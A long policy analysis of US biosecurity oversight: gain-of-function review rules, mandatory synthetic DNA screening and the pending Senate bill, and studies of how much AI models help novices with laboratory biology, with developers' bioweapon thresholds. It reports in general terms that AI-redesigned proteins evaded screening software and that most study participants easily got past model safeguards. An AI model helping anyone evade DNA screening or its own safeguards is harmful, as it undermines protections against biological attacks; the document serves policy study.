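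Allen Segal, the chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, saw some value in holding foreign laboratories to American standards, but within the United States he preferred spending on safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research", he said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also feared that the policy would leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. Better facilities would reduce the chance of a leak but would do much less to stop someone from misusing published results.

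Lipsitch had spent more than a decade asking for stricter rules, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as an attempt to protect scientists' grants. He said the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. Nobody outside the administration can verify its intention, but the tuberculosis pauses show that a broad definition had already stopped work far from the original dispute. NIH paused those projects under the 2025 order, before the new review body existed, so if the new review works, it might still let many of them resume.

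The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the review body. It gives them 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until both the body and the guidance were in place. By early December 2026 the government had apparently announced neither, although the 90-day and 120-day periods had ended.

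### What funding conditions can and cannot do

A company that takes no federal money can still do dangerous gain-of-function research without breaking the policy. Universities with federal life-science funding must report each year on any such work in their privately funded projects, but the policy only "strongly encourages" them to have procedures to stop it. The threat of losing grants may deter a large university, but it means little to a private laboratory with a wealthy backer. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency were paying for research on pandemic prevention.

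The government's influence abroad also depends on its grants. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that NIH made an average of 2,040 awards a year to projects with foreign components in the fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and 38% fewer on average in 2025 and 2026. Most of those projects did not involve dangerous pathogens, but a foreign laboratory that loses its American grant no longer has to follow the grant's conditions. The government had reason to worry about foreign oversight. After the pandemic, the Wuhan Institute of Virology refused to cooperate with its American partner, and investigators could not retrieve records of NIH-funded research. In 2023 the GAO found that NIH had been slow to manage the risks of funding research abroad. Cutting a grant keeps taxpayers' money out of a risky experiment, but the experiment can continue if someone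 else pays for it.

Public bodies have stopped research quickly but taken much longer to decide what may resume. NIH acted on the 2025 order within two days, but the replacement policy took over fourteen months. In both 2014 and 2025 the government paused the work before writing the rules, and neither pause was set to expire if the rules were late. Officials could miss a deadline with few consequences for themselves, while scientists with paused projects had no restart date. The 2026 policy allows a 30-day review for emergencies and matters critical to national security, but only the heads of research agencies or their representatives can request it.

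A government can also bring together expertise that few companies have. The review body is to include specialists in microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, farming, law enforcement and national security, a wider range than at the Geneva meeting on H5N1. The intelligence agencies may also give it information. But it will mostly see projects that a scientist or funder has already flagged as a concern, so its expertise is useful only if they recognise the danger first.

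The new body must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, which addresses some of the GAO's complaints about P3CO. The body may leave out anything that would endanger security or reveal confidential business information, and agencies are to treat reports on privately funded work as proprietary where appropriate. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of why a project is dangerous could help someone repeat it. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether reviewers treat similar projects alike.

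Four successive administrations have changed the rules through executive policy. The Obama administration imposed the first pause, the first Trump administration lifted it, the Biden administration widened the categories, and the second Trump administration replaced them with a ban. A 2022 law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the White House to keep and update a policy on enhanced pathogens with "a clear scope", but it lets the White House decide what that scope is. Another administration could therefore change the scope without a vote in Congress, and laboratories planning multi-year experiments have to allow for that.

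NIH is rewriting the laboratory safety guidelines it first issued in 1976, after the Asilomar conference. A draft (NIH, 2026) would extend them from recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA to all biohazards, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The public could comment until 19 October 2026.

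## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Synthesis screening means checking an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before filling it. A laboratory that takes no government money can ignore grant conditions, but it probably still buys DNA from a company, which can refuse the order. Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the 2000s. In November 2026 the US government issued a policy that will require scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but everyone else in the United States may still buy from suppliers that don't.

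### What happens to an order

The customer sends the supplier a sequence, and software compares it with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If nothing matches and the customer seems genuine, the supplier makes and ships the DNA. A match goes to a human reviewer. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier then investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence.

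A laboratory working on a vaccine or a diagnostic test may need a piece of a dangerous virus, so when an order produces a match, the reviewer has to work out whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The company can then fill, delay or reject the order (ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*). The industry's common protocol also covers record keeping and when to report a troubling order to the authorities (The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). US guidance from 2023 extends the customer check to everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, including the end user if someone else places the order (ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*).

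### Who pays for the check

The supplier pays for screening. Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that genes were getting steadily cheaper to make while the cost of screening an order hardly changed. Software does most of the screening, but a highly paid employee has to spend time on near matches. As genes get cheaper, screening takes up a larger share of the revenue from each sale.

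The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the cost of screening modest, but said that some companies in the United States and many abroad skip it to save money, and that this gives them a market advantage. Even a modest cost can decide a sale, because a scientist who orders a harmless gene gets the same DNA from either company and has no personal reason to pay more or wait longer for a check meant to stop someone else. Gammack adds that a responsible company must sometimes turn away revenue that a less careful competitor may accept. Emily Leproust, chief executive of the supplier Twist Bioscience, has said that the vast majority of companies are good actors but some are not, according to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026).

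The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry body behind the common screening protocol, estimated in 2017 that its members made up about 80% of the global commercial market (Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*). That is high coverage for a voluntary scheme, but the people screening is meant to stop are likely to look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

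### From company practice to a condition of funding

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with this experiment because it made the dual-use problem plain. Someone who knew a virus's sequence might no longer need a sample of the virus, and rules on who may hold listed pathogens would do little to stop that person. In 2006 the NSABB, the board that later reviewed the H5N1 papers, advised the US government to issue screening guidelines, according to a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI).

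Companies acted before the government did. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 with a shared protocol for checking sequences and customers. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance that November, received 22 responses, and released the final version, the voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010.

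*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made a reasonable case at the time for leaving screening voluntary. It argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology moves, and it preferred industry guidelines with some government encouragement. The government's later record supports the point about speed. The IGSC updated its protocol in 2017, but in July 2023 *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act*, Hickenlooper and Budd's (2023) summary of their Senate bill, still criticized HHS for not having revised its guidance since 2010. Although IGSC members can update their protocol quickly, it does not apply to companies that never join.

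HHS revised the guidance in 2023 to cover customers as well as suppliers, and to recommend that makers of benchtop synthesis machines check sequences before the machines produce them. The guidance was still voluntary. The first binding rule on screening came from newer concerns about AI, when President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, directed officials to make screening a condition of research funding.

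The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from companies that complied with it. The government gave suppliers no direct orders, but a company that didn't screen would lose a large group of buyers. Gronvall had recommended in 2019 that the government use its purchasing power this way, to turn screening from a burden into a commercial advantage. Suppliers attested to their own compliance, as Eurofins Genomics does in its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a notice in which it "self-attests" that it meets the framework.

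The duties under the US framework for screening synthetic DNA orders were due to begin on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 required agencies to revise or replace the framework. On the government's page about it, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR promised an update once the new version was ready.

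For the next eighteen months it was hard to tell what rule applied. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the order had countermanded the funding requirements and left the way forward uncertain. Yet in October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the federal standard was still due to change on the 13th of that month. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The government had made the same move from a list to a judgement of consequences for gain-of-function research. The guidance on how suppliers should make that judgement had not appeared.

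### The policy of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, about fifteen months after the deadline in the executive order. It takes effect in stages until October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

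Recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run its orders through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Chan and colleagues raised the problem that a laboratory with its own machine doesn't need a supplier's consent, and this requirement addresses part of it.

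The penalties are the same as in the July policy on gain-of-function research: loss of funding, up to five years of exclusion, and possible liability under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The bigger change from 2024 is that NIST will now check the screening, whereas suppliers used to attest to their own compliance. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and their software by simulating an attacker. The company still decides on each order, but a public body decides what counts as dangerous and tests whether the company catches it. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news report in *Science*.

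Endy also doubted that NIST would have the money. The agency has much to do in little time, and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the tests are late or superficial, certification will be little more than the self-attestation it replaced. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague, and he expected it to add greatly to the work of institutions' biosafety officers. Gillum and Moritz (2025), in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, had already warned that this kind of rule could overburden institutions with few resources.

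The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Officials are supposed to implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. Esvelt hoped that suppliers would screen every customer anyway. Suppliers that serve both customers covered by the policy and customers who aren't may well do so, because running two systems is inconvenient. Suppliers with only private customers don't have that reason to screen, and they save money by not screening.

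Gronvall's other reservations were that the policy applies only in the United States, that it does less about machines laboratories already own than about new ones, and that synthesis isn't the only way to alter DNA. She considered screening necessary, but wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

### Screening software and AI-designed sequences

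Even a verified screener can catch only what its designers know how to recognise. Most systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack notes that AI is helping scientists design sequences less obviously related to anything in nature.

Researchers led by a team at Microsoft tested DNA screening software in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. In computer tests, some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade the software, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous if made. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

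The paper includes the general findings but not the most sensitive data. A non-profit organisation holds those data and gives them to readers whose identity and purpose it has checked. The plan to redact the H5N1 papers had no such channel, but this one was ready when the paper came out. Sharing the details selectively was also easier in this case because the people who most needed them were a small group of screening specialists, many of whom had already helped with the fixes.

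After finding the gap, the researchers voluntarily told the companies and waited, but the next person to find one may not. Hindustan Times argues that someone has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them. Under the November policy, NIST is responsible for much of that.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, are less confident about how long screening will remain effective. They work at Sentinel Bio, which has funded DNA screening for years. They celebrated the November policy but reported that advances in AI may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. Sentinel is funding better methods and remains optimistic, but says it would move its money elsewhere if screening became much less robust than it had hoped. A funder has little to gain from criticizing its own main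 project, so the warning deserves some weight.

By 2030, Sentinel wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants published information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This last goal partly conflicts with accountability, because a public list of companies that failed NIST's tests would inform attackers as well as honest customers.

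### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Only Congress can extend the duty to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do so, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It went to the Senate's commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

The bill applies to "covered providers". According to a summary by BillTrack50, these are companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or that produce and distribute the machines for making it. On that definition, a laboratory that makes DNA only for its own use has no duty to screen, regardless of who funds it, but the company that sold it the machine does.

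Under a US Senate bill, the Secretary of Commerce would write and enforce rules for screening synthetic DNA orders. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists identity checks on customers, outside assessments and audits of suppliers, and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. NIST would run a "sandbox" where officials and companies could try out biosecurity tools before any become compulsory (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The executive branch would also have to review all its biosecurity powers and plan how to fill the gaps. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a more complete system (U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*).

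| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of November 2026 | S. 3741, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Scientists with federal life-science grants, through their choice of supplier | The same | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines to make it |
| Who sets the screening standard | White House science office | NIST, under a White House policy | Secretary of Commerce |
| Who checks the suppliers | Suppliers attest for themselves | NIST | Assessors, with audits |
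| Consequence of a breach | Breach of a condition of funding | Loss of funding, exclusion for up to five years, possible lawsuit | Civil penalties of up to $500,000 or $750,000 |

The bill has drawn little opposition. In a hostile newsletter article, *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, Fleetwood objects that the government would gain control over sequences that scientists need for vaccines as well as those an attacker might want. The bill requires suppliers to check orders for such sequences but does not ban them. Fleetwood is right, though, that the list of sequences to be checked matters. The Secretary would draw it up in consultation with other agencies, industry and academics, and anyone ordering a listed sequence would have to explain why. If sequences were added carelessly, honest scientists would face delays.

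Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names a different danger, regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape a rule for their own benefit. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill partly because many leading US companies already meet such standards. A mandate would therefore cost those companies less than it would cost a small newcomer, so large suppliers have something to gain from it.

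Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. The House has a separate bipartisan bill, which ChinaTalk describes as narrower. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the merged bill to cover resellers too, give Commerce a year to issue binding rules, and require a review every two years. The November policy provides for a review only every four years, and any later president can withdraw it.

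### Suppliers in other countries

Much of the market would remain outside an American law. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, which argues that the United States should raise screening in its AI talks with China. Neither government would have to concede much, and without an agreement, customers could order from whichever country has looser screening rules.

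Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in 2024. It is voluntary, so it resembles the American guidance of 2010 and 2023 more than the policy of 2026. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would go further by placing legal duties on suppliers, as S. 3741 would. The Act needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. New Zealand also has a screening policy. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

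Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell to American laboratories would have to screen their orders, and might then screen orders from all its customers. This is plausible for a large exporter but much less so for a company that sells only in its own country.

### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called on Congress to make screening mandatory, in a letter reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The heads of four leading AI developers signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft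 AI (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Christine Wormuth, who runs NTI, also signed and called mandatory screening a practical way to reduce the risk while new tools outpace safeguards.

AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The letter's signatories concede that the evidence on what this means for present threats is "genuinely mixed", but they expect the systems to keep improving and see a real possibility that lack of knowledge will stop fewer people from obtaining biological weapons. They say screening would be worthwhile regardless of AI, because scientists have known about the weakness for decades and the remedy is well understood and disrupts little.

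They put unusual emphasis on record-keeping. If suppliers keep a record of every order, investigators can trace a threat back to its source even when the first check missed it. The records may also deter people who know about them. In the letter, they ask Congress to act during its current session and invite states to set their own requirements, provided these follow existing federal and industry guidelines. Gammack credited California for such a bill but feared that differing state laws would be hard to administer.

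The letter's signatories ask for duties on companies that sell DNA and the machines that make it, but none on AI models. ChinaTalk counts this as an advantage because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and little on AI development. It also means that four chief executives were recommending a rule for an industry other than their own. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and many signatories had no AI company to protect. Screening also works whichever model a customer used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But the letter is not evidence that screening would be enough on its own, or that AI developers need no binding rules.

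### Why suppliers asked for a law, and what carries over to AI

The DNA suppliers' support is more striking because they would bear the cost. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. "Companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them," Gammack writes. "Synthetic DNA providers do." The main reason he gives is competition from companies that don't screen. He also fears that one supplier's failure could undo everyone else's work. A disaster traced to one company's DNA would presumably hurt the reputation of all of them. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, likewise argues that universal screening serves both the industry's economic interests and national security.

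AI developers face a similar commercial problem. Careful biology safeguards cost a developer money and annoy some honest users, who can switch to a model with fewer restrictions. The DNA suppliers' experience suggests that voluntary action can cover most of an industry but not all of it, and that companies may welcome a common rule once they have paid to meet it. The November policy also shows that a public body can test private safeguards without taking over every decision.

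The check itself is harder to copy for AI models. A DNA order is a single purchase of a physical product that has to be shipped to an address. Software can compare its fixed sequence with a list, the supplier can look up the buyer, and the new policy requires records to be kept for at least eight years. People can ask an AI model for the same knowledge in countless ways, and most who ask have good reasons. Nobody can draw up a database of dangerous questions the way NIST can maintain a list of dangerous sequences. A developer can log a conversation, but the log doesn't show what the user did with the answer or whom they told.

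An AI developer also has much less time to decide than a DNA supplier. A supplier with doubts about an order can hold the DNA until the customer's institution replies, but a developer has to decide in the moments before the answer appears, unless it has already found out who is asking.

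## How much AI helps with dangerous biology, and how developers set thresholds

Before a developer blocks a biology question, it needs to estimate how much the answer would help an attacker. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with other available resources, such as a search engine or a textbook. They can't measure it directly because nobody can run a test in which someone builds a bioweapon, as Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND pointed out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Even making the components of one for a study would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers instead watch people do harmless laboratory work or give them hard questions to answer at a computer. In February 2026, two studies, one using each method,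 reached very different results.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

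Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that could not produce anything dangerous. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

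Most forecasters had expected AI to help a great deal. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting came closest. This is a reason not to rely on expert opinion alone when setting a limit, though the groups were too small to prove that virologists are poor judges of novices.

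AI developers were involved in the trial. Its three funders were the Frontier Model Forum (the industry body of the large developers), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from six technology companies helped design or run the study. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The advance registration and blind judging also made it hard for anyone to influence the result.

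### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

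The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures in the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

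Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Still, it suggests that the models of mid-2025 are unlikely to give novices a fivefold or tenfold boost on an average task.

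Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the trial implied about actual danger. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said that a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without would raise it to 0.7%. These are guesses about a rare event, but they show that even people who took the trial seriously treated it as a small part of the risk.

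### Test scores

The computer-based evidence looks more alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. For each question, the person or model must pick out every correct statement from a list, which partly explains why experts score low. Hindustan Times reported that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models.

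Scores from different developers aren't always comparable. Many of the test's 279 questions need images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 text questions. It warns against reading its results as a score on the whole test.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave such questions to people instead of to models alone. Most of the team came from SecureBio or from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They recruited 57 novices and compared performance with and without AI on eight sets of tasks, including the virology test. Participants with AI could use several mid-2025 models at once, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI also outscored experts on two of the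 other three sets with expert scores.

The headline result that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. Forty-seven of the 57 participants did the coding tasks, usually one each, so the results for the written tests, including the virology test, came from only ten people, who answered many questions. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison.

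AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this turned the task from finding information into reading it. If they are right, much of AI's advantage in the other tasks came from helping participants find and sort published knowledge.

They also wrote that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure counts people who gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because it could include people whose questions no safeguard blocked. Still, it suggests that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely got in the way of this kind of question.

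### Why the scores and the laboratory disagree

Test questions come with the problem already described in expert terms, but a novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the AI's advice. In the Active Site trial, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies, and people with AI requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without it. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied cold war weapons programmes, said in the same article that a user who needs the help can't tell when it is bad.

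Some laboratory skills are also physical. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter users. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

It is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the real danger. METR argues that it might understate what models can do, because participants were slow to learn how to use them and other people can build more helpful tools on top of a model. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and join the steps together. The test scores leave out all of these factors, so they are better evidence of what a model knows than of what a person could do with it.

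### Newer models and trained users

Both studies used models that developers had released by August 2025. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. That finding is about written plans, but the institute has also done laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues class among the earlier hands-on studies. Those studies had ten or fewer participants or ran for a short time.

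The main public evidence on 2026 models comes from a developer, Anthropic. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview by asking biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for recovering a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol with the new model, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Protocols had more failures with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, which suggests that such small trials are noisy. In another exercise, participants drew up plans for a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical shortcomings.

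These results fit the view of Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees may gain more from AI than novices do. Experts can ask better questions and catch more of the errors. Torres said the field still lacked good data on whether laboratory experts or skilled AI users gain most. If laboratory experts do, developers have most reason to fear misuse by the people they most want to serve.

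Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026, and Torres thought newer models were less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. By the autumn, apparently nobody had published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. In August, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks (quoted in Hindustan Times). SecureBio made a similar argument that month in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, using an index that combines several tests into one score. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told The Irish Times in September that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk.

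### From results to thresholds

Developers have to decide before such a consensus exists. METR notes that four leading models came out during the Active Site trial, and a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. So developers mostly use quicker tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

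The companies compare the results with thresholds they have written themselves. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help a capable team, for example one with moderate resources and expert backing, to cause harm far beyond that of Covid-19 with new weapons.

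OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "High" level that resembles CB-1. It applies to a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Both companies first applied their stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out the level of uplift its policy then described, according to a summary of its *System card*, the report that accompanies a new model. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The Active Site result, which came seven months later, doesn't show that these decisions were wrong. The companies were deciding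 whether they could rule out a serious danger, and a trial too small to detect a doubling could not have done that.

METR, in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, also defends building safeguards early, because classifiers take months to develop and trying them on real users helps reduce false positives. METR accepts that a company might release a model first and tighten its safeguards after a trial, but only if the company can still change the model's settings, which rules out open-weight models.

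Anthropic's 2026 verdicts show its confidence slipping on the higher threshold:

| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | New weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | "Hard to be confident"; safeguards applied | Below the threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Treated as reaching it | Below, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Treated as reaching it | Below; no more dangerous than Mythos 5 |
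| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Reaches it | Below, with "some uncertainty" |

Anthropic reached its CB-2 verdict for Mythos Preview mainly from the opinions of experts who had tried the model. They found it strong at combining published knowledge but weak at judging which plans were feasible. The model scored so well on many of the objectively marked tests that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them. The company acknowledged that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments".

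The wording of CB-2 has also caused difficulty. Taken literally, it covers any model that gives a capable team "significant help", and Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview report that many models already do this by making people more productive. It said it meant something larger, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but placed it below CB-2. By September, Anthropic was describing the threshold as the ability to replace rare expert talent. The narrower reading is sensible, because a threshold that every useful model crosses can't distinguish between them, but Anthropic set out that reading in the same report in which it assessed its own new model.

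### Who checks the developer's verdict

Anthropic designs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and sells the model. One of its employees, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. The company has a commercial incentive to find a model safe enough to release, but this doesn't always determine the result. Anthropic has repeatedly placed models at CB-1 on uncertain evidence, even though doing so obliges it to maintain costly safeguards.

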